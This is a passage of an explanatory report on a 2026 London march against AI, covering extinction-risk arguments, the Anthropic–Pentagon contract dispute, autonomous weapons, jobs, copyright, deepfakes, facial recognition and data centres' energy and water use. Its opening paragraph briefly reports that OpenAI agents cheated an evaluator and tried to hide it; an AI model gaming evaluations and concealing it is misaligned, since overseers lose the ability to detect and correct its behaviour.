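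The third step is more open to doubt. A system could be good at reaching goals without wanting power, or brilliant at mathematics without caring whether anyone switches it off. Developers also choose which systems to keep, and can retrain or delete those that misbehave. Supporters of the argument can reply that such control only works if developers notice the misbehaviour, and OpenAI's agents tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator.

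Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before AI could kill hundreds of millions of people. This is plausible, and aviation became safe this way. So far the evidence is mixed. After the summer's break-ins, Amodei called for slower development, but Hendrix reports that the Trump administration rejected a slowdown because it wanted to stay ahead of China.

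Each side also suspects that the other hasn't understood the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. In the 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers who answered a question about people's concerns over future AI thought those concerns were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

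### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The march took place at the end of a week in which Anthropic clashed with the American military over its contract. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the use of its AI for mass surveillance inside the United States or for lethal autonomous weapons, but the two sides couldn't agree on the wording, as Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* explains. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. He gave military contractors six months to stop using its AI.

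OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the main supplier. It said its contract had safeguards, but Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that they were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views. OpenAI objected to the government's treatment of Anthropic, but some critics thought it had helped the Pentagon punish Anthropic by accepting the contract.

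On 5 March, five days after the march, the Pentagon said it had formally notified Anthropic of the decision. The defence company Lockheed Martin said it would follow the ban. Both AI companies were reportedly still negotiating, with OpenAI seeking to add more safeguards after its first attempt failed to reassure the public, and Amodei in talks as late as the night before the notice. That week, there was a small protest about the contract outside OpenAI's San Francisco office.

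Irina Tavera of PauseAI mentioned the dispute in her speech in London, although the marchers Transformer asked about it hadn't been following it. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), the first-time protester recalls hearing that Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon's demands, when in fact the Pentagon was punishing the company for refusing them.

But Anthropic wasn't against military AI. The armed forces already used Claude widely, including to analyse data for strikes on Iran, and the company had recently entered a Pentagon contest for swarms of autonomous drones. Amodei said he objected to autonomous weapons because Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to operate them.

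### Should machines decide whom to kill?

Amodei's objection will no longer apply if the technology gets good enough, but many campaigners believe a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. They also ask who would be responsible for a wrongful death when the commander didn't choose the target and the programmer didn't know there would be a target.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons could react faster than people and keep soldiers out of danger. A drone that can find its own target also keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Armies therefore have a strong reason to build such weapons even if they would prefer that nobody did, much like AI companies in a race.

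The student who spoke outside Meta said the Pentagon was already building such weapons, according to Evans. Tavera's comparison with nuclear weapons is somewhat encouraging, because rival powers have agreed to limit those. Inspectors can check those limits by counting missiles and looking for enriched uranium, but a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update.

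On 21 November 2026, nearly nine months after the march, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. Experts now have two years to write a text, but governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision creates no new legal limit on the weapons that Tavera and the student warned about until governments adopt a binding text.

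## What did marchers say about jobs, creative work, deepfakes and surveillance?

Many marchers worried less about extinction or autonomous weapons than about what AI was already doing to people's work, pictures and privacy. Rachael Kent spent a whole speech on the power of technology companies, and Lydia, the host, led chants about jobs, data and children, but job losses and copied artwork otherwise came up mainly on placards and in conversation. Intelligibberish reported placards warning about deepfakes, but no account of the day mentions a speech about deepfakes or police facial recognition. PauseAI had promised testimony from people already affected by AI and said afterwards that the march had included some, but no account describes any.

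Harry Atkinson of Pull the Plug complained that "a sandwich is more regulated than AI", Intelligibberish reported. Britain has no general law on AI, but its laws on redundancy, copyright, sexual offences and data protection all apply to AI. These laws already prohibited some, but not all, of what the marchers objected to.

### Jobs

An older man on the march wore a sandwich board that read "AI? Over my dead body". He told Heaven, the MIT Technology Review reporter, that unemployment worried him and that the devil finds work for idle hands. The volunteer from Extinction Rebellion UK met teachers, artists, programmers and writers worried about their livelihoods.

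A passing lawyer asked her whether she worried about jobs for her son, and she replied that young people adapt better than adults expect. The lawyer feared for his own job because AI "writes better than me sometimes".

AI usually takes over some of a person's tasks before the whole job. Suppose a lawyer spends 40% of the week drafting documents, and AI halves the time this takes. The lawyer now has a fifth of the week free, so a firm with ten such lawyers could do the same work with eight. But if the firm cut its prices and got 25% more work as a result, it would still need all ten. Whether AI destroys jobs therefore depends on both how good the AI is and how much more of a service people buy when it gets cheaper.

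Junior staff are probably more at risk than the lawyer, because firms tend to give them the routine drafting and research. A firm can also reduce its junior staff without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people. In 2025 Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, found signs of this in millions of British job adverts and LinkedIn profiles. After the release of ChatGPT, firms whose staff did a lot of work that chatbots can help with cut employment by about 4.5%, and junior jobs by 5.8%, compared with other firms. If he is right, the volunteer was too optimistic about her son.

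A Morgan Stanley survey, which Bloomberg reported in January 2026, had more negative results. British companies that had used AI for at least a year said it had led to a net loss of 8% of their jobs over the previous 12 months, the worst result in the five countries surveyed. But the bank had picked industries it expected AI to affect, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole economy.

Campaigners often use a weaker statistic from the job site Adzuna, which found that adverts for entry-level jobs fell by 32% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and May 2025. But entry-level jobs fell from 28.9% of Adzuna's adverts to 25%, so adverts as a whole must have fallen by about a fifth. Late 2022 was also close to the peak of a hiring boom after the pandemic.

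Higher taxes and wages are another explanation. In April 2025 the government raised employers' national insurance from 13.8% to 15%, and the minimum wage for 18- to 20-year-olds rose by 16%. Both made young workers more expensive. But the extra cost fell most heavily on shops, pubs and restaurants, where chatbots can do little of the work, so these increases don't easily explain what Klein Teeselink found. A better objection to his study is that software companies, which are among the most exposed to AI, hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose.

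Evans likened these fears to those of the 1970s, when, he recalled, experts predicted that the silicon chip would leave almost everyone in Britain idle by 1999. Instead, the number of people in work has grown from about 25 million at the end of the 1970s to about 34 million. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of mass unemployment, but it is less comforting for any particular worker, because the new jobs often went to different people in different places. AI could also differ from earlier machines if it learns to do the new jobs too.

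Evans added that viewers still prefer a human to present the weather. That preference may protect weather presenters' jobs, but few clients care whether a person writes the first draft of their contract.

The figures being cited by October 2026 were more alarming, but not always more informative. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* cites an estimate that AI could displace one in 11 workers, 5,000 job cuts at Barclays, and a survey in which 35% of graduates thought AI threatened their career prospects. The one-in-11 figure is a forecast, the survey measures opinion, and the article doesn't show that AI caused the Barclays cuts.

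Lawyers have some protection that illustrators and programmers lack, because a regulated person has to answer for legal work. A writer in the Law Gazette, a trade paper for solicitors, worried that AI would give advice without such safeguards, and privately wished success to the protesters outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved a firm called Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help small businesses recover debts, but its solicitors remain responsible for the results. The High Court warned lawyers that June to check what AI wrote for them. In one of the cases that prompted the warning, 18 of the 45 judgments cited by the claimant's side did not exist.

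British employers are free to replace people with AI. A job is redundant if the employer needs fewer people to do that kind of work, whether because of AI or falling sales. An employer who plans to make 20 or more people redundant at one workplace within 90 days has to consult them first, and redundant staff with at least two years' service are entitled to a payment. These protections don't cover graduates the firm never hired.

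Since February 2026, an employer that uses a fully automated process to reject an applicant has had to tell them it did so, let them challenge the decision and have a person review it if they ask.

### Creative work

The picture-book maker with the flag reading "AI is the thief of everything" told Transformer that AI was "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". A friend who came with her wondered whether a time would come when they didn't have to make work at all.

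These are two complaints that need different remedies. The first is that companies copied the illustrators' pictures without asking or paying, and the second is that publishers may now buy fewer pictures from people. Even if a company paid every illustrator a fair price for the copying, it could still put them out of work.

To train an image generator, developers first copy a huge number of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. They add random noise to each picture, have the model predict that noise, and then adjust the numbers inside the model to make its next prediction slightly better. After enough training, the model can turn pure noise into a new picture that fits a caption.

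AI companies argue that a model learns from pictures without storing them, and the sizes mostly support this. An early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion took up about four gigabytes and was trained on roughly two billion pictures. That leaves about two bytes per picture, enough for two letters of text. But Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed in 2023 that the model could reproduce about 100 of its training pictures almost exactly. Most of these had appeared many times in the training data. "Regurgitating" therefore accurately describes what the model does with only a few of its training pictures.

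The illustrators can reply that the developers had to copy the pictures to train the model, so it doesn't matter what the finished model contains. This is their best argument in British law. Anyone who copies a whole picture normally needs the owner's permission. An exception for computer analysis has existed since 2014, but it covers only non-commercial research.

In December 2024 the government proposed a much wider exception, which would let companies train commercial models on any work they had lawful access to unless the owner had opted out. Ministers hoped this would attract AI developers to Britain. Creators objected that they would have to find and protect every copy of their work online, including copies other people had posted. About 11,500 people and organisations responded to the consultation. Of those who used the online form, 3% supported the government's plan and 88% wanted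 companies to need a licence in every case. People with a grievance are more likely to respond, so these figures don't measure public opinion, but they made the plan hard to defend.

The House of Lords then tried several times to make AI companies reveal which works they had used. The government resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 only obliged ministers to publish two reports by 18 March 2026, less than three weeks after the march. When ministers published them, they dropped their preference for the opt-out plan but didn't propose a new law to replace it, so the existing rules stayed in place.

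This was only a defensive victory for creators. In June 2026 the Labour MP John McDonnell told a packed meeting of freelance journalists in Parliament that they were "not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments", according to The Freelance's *‘No means no’* (2026). Five children's book illustrators, including Chris Haughton and Benji Davies, have since started a campaign called We Are Better Than This, which asks supporters to sign a petition to make AI companies disclose their training data.

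Disclosure matters because an illustrator who can't show that a company copied a picture has little chance of suing over it. It also matters where the training took place. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its Stable Diffusion model, but dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the model was itself an illegal copy, because the model didn't store Getty's pictures. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on that point. If the ruling stands, a company can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain without a licence from British artists.

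American law has set some limits on AI companies, though. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies of their books. The judge had ruled that training on books was lawful but keeping a library of pirated ones was not.

It is harder to measure how much work creators have lost. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to AI. In a 2025 survey of 258 published novelists by researchers at Cambridge, 39% said their income had already suffered because of AI and 51% thought it was likely to replace their work entirely. A third of the novelists used AI themselves, mostly for tasks such as looking things up. Both surveys relied on people's own accounts, and those who had lost work had more reason to reply. An illustrator also can't easily tell whether a publisher who stopped calling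 had switched to AI or just had less money.

Even a law that required licences for all training would not address the illustrators' worry about models imitating their style, because copyright protects particular pictures, not styles. Anyone may paint foxes in the style of a favourite picture book, and a model trained only on licensed pictures could do the same in a few seconds.

### Deepfakes and slop

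Speakers said little about deepfakes. One of the hosts repeatedly mentioned threats to children, women and young girls, which may have been a reference to deepfakes. Two months earlier, sexual deepfakes had been among the biggest AI stories in Britain.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, often in public replies to the women's own posts. The software keeps the face and background and replaces the clothes with an invented body. The woman's colleagues or classmates may not know the body isn't hers, and the image is humiliating even if they do. Making a convincing fake used to take some skill, but with an image generator it takes only a photograph and a one-sentence request.

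The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted pictures of people in swimwear as well as more explicit ones, and it didn't check whether each person was real or had consented. The number of illegal images must therefore have been smaller, though probably still very large.

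British law already covered part of this. Making sexual images of children, including fake ones, was illegal long before generative AI. Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent became an offence in England and Wales in January 2024, but making one and keeping it was still legal. Parliament voted to change this in 2025, in the same Act that dealt with copyright, but ministers had not brought the change into force by the time of the Grok scandal. They then hurried to do so, and since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create such an image or ask someone else to. The offence covers people shown naked, in underwear or in a sexual act, but it is less clear whether it covers a fake picture of someone in a bikini.

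Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content and take it down, and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Within days, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. This suggests the threat of a large fine can work quickly, although X was also under pressure from other governments.

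The case also exposed a gap in the law. The Act covers what users share with each other and what search engines find, but doesn't clearly cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person in private. Ofcom therefore investigated X and not xAI, the company that built Grok. In February the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. It also planned to ban "nudification" apps and make platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint.

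These measures will work better against big companies than against individuals. Anyone with a good home computer can download an image model and remove its safeguards, and no regulator sees what they make. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets child abuse images taken down, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Better detection may explain some of that increase, but hardly all of it.

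Adults have much less protection against non-sexual deepfakes of their faces or voices. People in Britain have no general right to control their own likeness. A celebrity can sue over a fake endorsement that misleads customers, but this is little use to people who aren't famous. On 30 November 2026, actors including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman demanded urgent action, The A.V. Club reported in *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses*.

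The marchers were more vocal about slop, the low-quality AI material that people publish in bulk. Heaven heard them chanting "Stop the slop". Several told Transformer that people mostly used AI for frivolous things such as memes, and that this wasn't worth the harm to people's ability to think. Slop is cheap to make and earns advertising money even if few people watch each item, so producing a lot of it is profitable. In late 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing set up a new YouTube account and found that about a fifth of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it were AI-made.

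Most slop is legal, and it would be hard to ban without also banning a lot of harmless, tasteless content. The fear that it would flood elections with lies had not come true by the general election of July 2024, when researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation. Image and video generators have improved greatly since then, so the finding is less reassuring now.

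### Surveillance and data

Outside Meta, Lydia asked whether the crowd trusted technology companies to protect their data. Pull The Plug was also worried about how the state used AI, partly because it believed, without giving a source, that "AI discriminates against women and just about any minority group". The volunteer from Extinction Rebellion UK thought of surveillance straight away when the lawyer asked about her biggest fears. She decided it was too hard to explain to a stranger in the middle of a march, and talked about data centres instead.

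Live facial recognition is the clearest British example. Police park a van with cameras in a busy street, and software turns every passing face into a list of numbers. It compares each list with those for people the police are looking for. If two are similar enough, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. The system checks everyone who walks past, though the police say they delete the data at once if there is no match.

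The Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025. The software produced 2,077 alerts, ten of which were wrong, and the police made 962 arrests. That is one false alert for every 315,000 faces, so London's police rarely get a wrong match, although the most common complaint about the technology is that it constantly picks out the wrong people.

Eight of the ten false alerts were for black people. This could be due partly to chance and partly to where the police parked the vans. But tests of another system, which police use to search their records for a face from CCTV, showed a serious bias. At one setting, the National Physical Laboratory found false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The Home Office published these results in December 2025 and said it had bought a better system. Pull the Plug was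 right that some police AI had treated minorities worse, but the problem depends heavily on the software and its settings.

More accurate software won't satisfy people who object to the cameras themselves. A perfect system would let the police track everyone at a protest, and the better it worked, the more it might put people off going. Supporters reply that officers have always looked for wanted people in crowds, and that the software does this faster and with fewer mistakes.

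At the time of the march, no Act of Parliament dealt specifically with live facial recognition. Police relied on their general powers and had to obey data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. A Home Office consultation on a dedicated law closed on 12 February 2026. Before receiving the responses, ministers had promised to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50.

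In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to use AI for surveillance and weapons. Real Media gave this as another reason to worry, but reported it a year later as if it had just happened.

The other part of Lydia's chant was about children. A spokesperson for Pull the Plug said in PauseAI's press release that politicians were giving AI the power to "hurt children". The group's main evidence was that one in four British teenagers used chatbots for mental health support. This matches a large survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales that the Youth Endowment Fund published in December 2025. The survey shows that many teenagers tell chatbots private things, but it doesn't show whether the chatbots help or harm them. A teenager on a long waiting list might be better off with a chatbot than with nothing. Data protection law covers these conversations, but chatbots don't have the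 duty of confidentiality that doctors have.

Mad Youth Organise doesn't think keeping children off social media is the solution. In March 2026, MPs rejected a blanket ban for under-16s and chose to give ministers more flexible powers after a consultation. Days later, the group protested outside Meta again. It also opposed the ban, but wanted its proposed tax on technology companies to help fund new community-run platforms, according to Newswav's *Activists gather at Meta London HQ to protest ‘dangerous’ social media firms*.

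### Rachael Kent and corporate power

Kent's speech was about who controls technology and what happens when nobody can hold them to account. She took her main example from her academic work, which is on how digital technology affects people's health, according to King's College London's *Dr Rachael Kent*. A social network earns more when people spend longer on it, so its software promotes whatever holds their attention. False claims about vaccines or "biohacking" often hold attention better than dull, accurate advice. Kent argued that without strong regulation health misinformation becomes a commercial advantage, Real Media reported. Evans remembered the speech as being about shrinking attention spans, which is how the same problem affects users.

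Ofcom can already do some of the auditing and punishing that Kent called for, because the Online Safety Act lets it demand information from platforms and fine them. But most false health claims are legal, and the Act does not require platforms to remove them for adults. Kent's proposals would need a new law, and Parliament would have to decide who judges which medical claims are false. This is difficult because official advice sometimes changes.

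Kent cited her own case against Apple as evidence that the law can restrain big companies. iPhone users could buy apps only through Apple's App Store, and Apple usually took 30% of the price. Kent sued on behalf of everyone affected who did not opt out. In October 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, ruled that Apple had abused its dominant position for about ten years. According to Hausfeld's *CAT rules unanimously in favour of Dr Kent against Apple’s App Store* (2025), a statement by her lawyers, it was the first British collective action of this kind to succeed at trial.

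The tribunal thought that 17.5% would have been a fair commission on the sale of an app, and that developers had passed about half of the extra cost on to customers. On a £10 app, Apple's commission was £3 when it should have been £1.75, so the customer paid about 63p too much. Over ten years, and across some 36 million users, the overcharges added up to around £1.5 billion, or an average of £42 per user.

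Kent had won her case against Apple by the time she spoke in King's Cross, but it was too early to say whether customers would get their money. Apple said the ruling took "a flawed view of the thriving and competitive app economy" (ARY News, *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions*). The Competition Appeal Tribunal refused to let Apple appeal, so it went to the Court of Appeal. A month after the march, that court had scheduled a hearing, according to *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling* (Zekaria, 2026). The final amount was also unsettled. Kent's lawyers had calculated damages up to February 2024, with interest, at £1.2 billion. In January 2026 the tribunal refused to let her extend the claim to cover purchases up to the date of the ruling, and it heard a second attempt in May.

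Some marchers didn't see what any of this had to do with AI. The link is that a company that controls the only route to its customers can set the terms, and many people expect a few AI companies to end up in that position. They haven't so far, because several companies sell similar chatbots, users can switch between them in minutes, and Chinese developers give some good models away. Companies that already control something else are a better comparison. Google, for example, can put an AI-written answer above the links in its search results, and a newspaper that wants readers from Google has little choice but to allow it. In January 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority proposed that publishers should be able to refuse this without disappearing from ordinary search results.

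The volunteer from Extinction Rebellion UK went further, arguing that customers have no power over AI companies because the companies' value comes from Pentagon contracts and sovereign wealth funds, not monthly subscriptions. This is wrong about OpenAI. It won a Pentagon contract in 2025 worth up to $200 million, but its revenue that year was about $13 billion, most of it from subscriptions, so a large boycott would hurt it. Her point about investors is better, since OpenAI was spending far more than it earned and depended on them to cover the difference.

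The courts remain a slow and expensive way to control such companies. Other cases since the march have had mixed results. Google agreed to pay British app developers £260 million over its commissions, according to Law360's *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim*. But a consumer group had to drop part of its $3 billion cloud storage claim against Apple because it ran short of funding, according to Law360's *Consumer Group Drops Part Of $3B Apple Claim Over Funding*.

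## What did marchers say about data centres?

Transformer found that the environment was "one of the most salient points" on the march, and that people often mentioned data centres and their water use. The volunteer from Extinction Rebellion UK also heard marchers worry about the energy data centres need and the extraction required to power them. Tom Stoneham, the philosopher from York, gave the only speech on the subject that any account describes.

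### The other protests that weekend

The environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated two days of protest against new data centres, on Friday 27 and Saturday 28 February. The listed supporters included Pull the Plug but not PauseAI. In *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (2026), Reuters expected the King's Cross march to be among the biggest events. Global Action Plan's own account, *Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026), includes the march and its call for citizens' assemblies but doesn't mention a pause.

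Most of the other protests were about particular sites. In Brick Lane, east London, campaigners wanted social housing on the site of a proposed data centre. In Potters Bar, campaigners talked to residents going to a developer's consultation event. People in North Ockendon, on London's eastern edge, objected to a 600-megawatt data centre and complained that 30 days was too short to digest more than 2,700 pages of documents. Other campaigners gathered outside the energy department in Westminster on the Friday. That day the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, admitted that the effect of data centres on Britain's climate targets was "inherently uncertain".

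The government had admitted a "serious logical error" in approving a large data centre in Iver, Buckinghamshire, without enough environmental protection, according to The Ecologist's *Hyperscale data centre protests* (2026). The Iver residents' association wanted all very large data centres halted until there had been a public inquiry, but said its members were not "Hi-Tech NIMBYs".

Seamus Dunne of Digital Realty, which runs more than 350 data centres, thought some of the protests were about that. He argued in Computer Weekly's *UK to see weekend protests against ‘dirty datacentres’* that people want a digital economy, so they need the buildings too. A poll by the industry body techUK only partly supports his view. It found 52% in favour of expanding data centres nationally and 44% locally, according to WiredGov's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?* The gap is only eight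 points, so most people who wouldn't support a data centre nearby probably don't support more elsewhere either.

### Was Stoneham's comparison fair?

Stoneham told the marchers that developers had asked for 50 gigawatts (GW) of electricity for 140 new data centres, Real Media reported. He said the whole country's demand had peaked at 45 GW on the coldest day of February.

His figures match those in Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026), which the energy regulator published about two weeks before the march. Ofgem gave the 45 GW peak for 11 February, without saying it was the coldest day, and later gave the same figure for the whole winter. If anything, Stoneham understated the requests. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), published in July, puts them at 73 GW for about 315 data centres. The 50 GW came from a voluntary survey of projects on the high-voltage transmission network, whereas the 73 GW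 also covers local networks, so the difference doesn't show how much requests grew.

The comparison's weakness is that it sets what developers have requested against what people actually use. Applying costs developers little, and land is worth much more once it has planning permission and a grid connection, so they apply for several sites at once. A developer who secures connections for five sites and sells only one may still make a profit. Some owners of planned battery sites also switched at least 9 GW of requests to data centres between May 2024 and August 2025.

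Only 32% of data centre projects had secured a customer in NESO's *Demand Call for Input* (2026), the survey behind the 50 GW figure. (NESO, the National Energy System Operator, runs Great Britain's electricity system.) Some developers said they couldn't sign up a customer until they had a firm connection date, so a project without one may still be viable. But Ofgem calculates that building the full 73 GW would cost £693 billion, or 23% of a year's GDP.

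On the other hand, developers of 71 data centres, totalling about 20 GW, said they had reached a final investment decision. At Ofgem's average cost, investors would already have committed around £190 billion, so some developers were probably using the term loosely. NESO warned that the answers showed "developer intent, not confirmed deliverability".

As a remedy, Ofgem has proposed a deposit of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt for data centres above 40 megawatts. The developer of a 100-megawatt site would have to guarantee between £24 million and £71 million, and would lose that money if it dropped out.

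### How much electricity would they use?

Data centres also use much less electricity than their connections allow. Operators need enough capacity for their busiest moments and for computers they haven't installed yet. NESO told Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee that, according to the industry, demand takes an average of seven years to build up after connection, and that some large sites might never reach their full capacity.

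NESO estimates that existing data centres, with 2.4 gigawatts (GW) of connected capacity, use 7.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, according to BeBeez's *UK grid operator high uncertainty on data center growth makes forecasting hard*. One GW running non-stop for a year uses 8.76 TWh, so these data centres were using about 36% of their capacity on average. NESO's forecast for 2030 implies average use of 44%.

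If developers built 30% of the 50 GW, or 15 GW, and those data centres ran at 44% of capacity, they would use 6.6 GW on average. Data centres run day and night, so their demand on a cold winter evening should be fairly close to that average. They would add about 15% to the 45 GW peak, instead of more than doubling it.

| Share of the 50 GW built | Capacity | Average use at 44% load | Average use at 80% load |
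|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 GW | 2.2 GW | 4 GW |
| 30% | 15 GW | 6.6 GW | 12 GW |
| 50% | 25 GW | 11 GW | 20 GW |
| 100% | 50 GW | 22 GW | 40 GW |

The added demand depends as much on the data centres' load as on the share of projects built. Load is hard to predict because companies training AI models may keep their chips busier than a bank does. At 80% load, building 30% of the projects would add more than a quarter to peak demand. Stoneham's comparison exaggerates the likely demand, but even a fraction of it would be a big change for the grid.

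NESO's central forecast for 2030, 5.2 GW of capacity and just over 20 TWh a year, is close to the lowest figure in the table. Great Britain uses roughly 300 TWh of electricity a year, so data centres' share would rise from about 2.5% to about 7%. Energy UK (2026), the energy companies' trade body, puts the current share lower, at 1–2%. NESO expects data centres to use between 30 and 71 TWh a year by 2050. It also says existing data centres mainly serve traditional customers such as banks, so it would be wrong to attribute most of their current electricity use to AI.

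More demand could even lower other people's bills, because much of the cost of the grid is fixed. Boswall calculates in *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend* that the average transmission charge would fall by £3.54 per megawatt-hour if data centres reached the government's target of 6 GW by 2030. That would save a typical household about £10 a year. But this estimate assumes that data centres don't make the grid more expensive, and Ofgem expects large projects to require costly reinforcement.

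### Strain on local grids

Britain doesn't seem about to run short of power. NESO expects the margin between supply and demand this winter to be about the same as in recent winters, partly because of new batteries, gas plants and wind farms, according to Electrical Review's *Storage growth helps offset demand rise in NESO winter margin forecast*.

The problem is local because most data centres are around London and in the South East, where they compete with other users for capacity on the same cables and substations. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned housing developers in three west London boroughs that they might have to wait until the 2030s for a connection, largely because data centres had taken the spare capacity. The problem has gone further in Ireland, where data centres use 20% of the country's electricity, according to Electric Insights' *AI and data centres push up Britain's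 electricity demand*. For several years, no new ones could connect to the grid around Dublin.

Building data centres in better locations would help. Wind farms in Scotland often have to switch off because the cables to the south are full, while gas plants elsewhere make up the difference. A data centre near the wind farms could use the surplus wind power. But NESO thinks at most 20% of future data centre demand could go to Scotland, even with strong incentives.

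### Is the worry about water overstated?

Some data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water, so they need a constant supply. Others pump the same water round a closed loop, cool it with fans or refrigeration, and need very little more after the first filling.

Data centres use about 0.05% of England's public water supply. That is about 6.6 million litres a day, as much as 20,000 homes use, according to figures from Water UK, the water companies' trade body, reported by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. Water UK expects this to rise to 19.8 million litres a day if capacity trebles by 2030. On hot days, use already reaches 14 million litres and could rise to 42 million, or 77 million if all the new data centres used as much water as the worst existing ones. By comparison, the 40% of England's golf courses that take their own water use about 24 million litres a day at their peak.

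techUK's *Data centre water use* adds that leaking pipes in England and Wales lose more water in a day than England's data centres use in a year. This is true, even on Water UK's higher estimate of their use.

Campaigners often relied on extreme figures. Before the weekend's protests, The Ecologist cited a Thames Water estimate that one data centre needs up to 19 million litres a day. That is nearly three times what Water UK says all data centres use together. Newer designs can use far less. The developers of Elsham Tech Park, a planned one-gigawatt site in Lincolnshire, told Computer Weekly's *Data dive* that it would use about 14,400 cubic metres a year, compared with the two million it would use if it relied on evaporation.

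*Data dive* also checked the claim that England will be short of five billion litres of water a day by 2050. The Government Digital Sustainability Alliance's *Water use in data centre and AI report* used that claim to argue for tighter rules. The figure assumes that water companies make no improvements. If they make the improvements they have planned, the companies forecast a surplus of 895 million litres a day, which would easily cover even Water UK's worst case for data centres' water use in 2030. But that surplus depends on the companies finishing the work on time.

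The best reply is that national averages don't show where and when data centres use water. The Environment Agency studied meter readings from about 200 data centres and found that their water use had a clear peak in summer, when everyone else needs more water too. Six users accounted for 65% of the total, according to The Ecologist's *Data centres cooling drives heatwave demand*. techUK found that about half of data centres use no water for cooling, but its survey was voluntary and covered 73 sites, and techUK concedes that it may have missed the largest new ones.

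Data centres can put serious pressure on local water supplies. Affinity Water, which supplies the cluster of data centres west of London, says it can spare 7.68 million litres a day for data centres across its whole area between 2025 and 2030. A request for one proposed data centre was for 21 million. The company's own rules would require it to refuse such a request, but its long-term plan didn't allow for the about 125 data centres planned or under construction in its region. Water UK made the same complaint about national planning to MPs in July, according to The Next Web's *Water UK says AI data centre plans ignore where the water comes*.

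Cooling data centres without water uses more electricity, because it relies on fans and refrigeration. Global Action Plan's *Not a drop to drink* (2026) argues that data centres' true water footprint is much larger when the water used by power stations is included. This argument is weaker in Britain than in many countries, because wind farms need almost no water and Britain's nuclear power stations use seawater for cooling.

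### Do data centres emit harmful infrasound?

One marcher claimed that data centres emit harmful infrasound, which is sound too low-pitched for people to hear unless it is very loud. Big fans and generators produce some infrasound, as do lorries and the wind, but there is no good evidence that it harms people at the levels found near data centres.

The closest evidence comes from research on wind turbines, which have prompted the same fear. In 2023 Nathaniel Marshall and colleagues in Sydney exposed 37 noise-sensitive adults to simulated turbine infrasound for 72 hours at a time, without telling them when it was on. The infrasound had no measurable effect on their sleep, mood or other signs of health, but recorded traffic noise did disturb their sleep. Three days in a laboratory can't rule out an effect after years of exposure, and a data centre doesn't sound exactly like a wind turbine.

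Audible noise is a better reason to object. Cooling fans can hum all night, and operators have to test their diesel generators regularly. WiredGov lists noise from both among the concerns about data centres, along with air pollution from the generators. Councils can deal with much of the noise by setting limits when they grant planning permission.

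## How well did the groups work together?

The organisers knew their supporters wanted different things, and they advertised this as a strength. On its event page, PauseAI wrote that groups with different concerns were uniting "to make all our voices louder". Most complaints about the partnership came from marchers, while the leaders of both groups were more positive.

### The case for marching together

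Maxime Fournes argued for the coalition in his speech outside Google DeepMind. According to Transformer, he said it may be time to listen when people with concerns as different as safety, labour, art and human dignity all conclude that AI should slow down.

It is doubtful that the artists, engineers and climate campaigners separately reached the same conclusion. If they had, they would be less likely to have all made the same mistake than 300 people with the same background. Fournes summarised what they had in common as "slow down", but Pull the Plug didn't mention slowing down on its sign-up form, and the citizens' assemblies it wanted could decide to speed AI up. A musician in Transformer's coverage wanted a licensing scheme. A chemistry researcher wanted to make it illegal for companies to profit from AI, according to Will Douglas Heaven's MIT Technology Review report, reproduced in Infotechzy's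 *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026).

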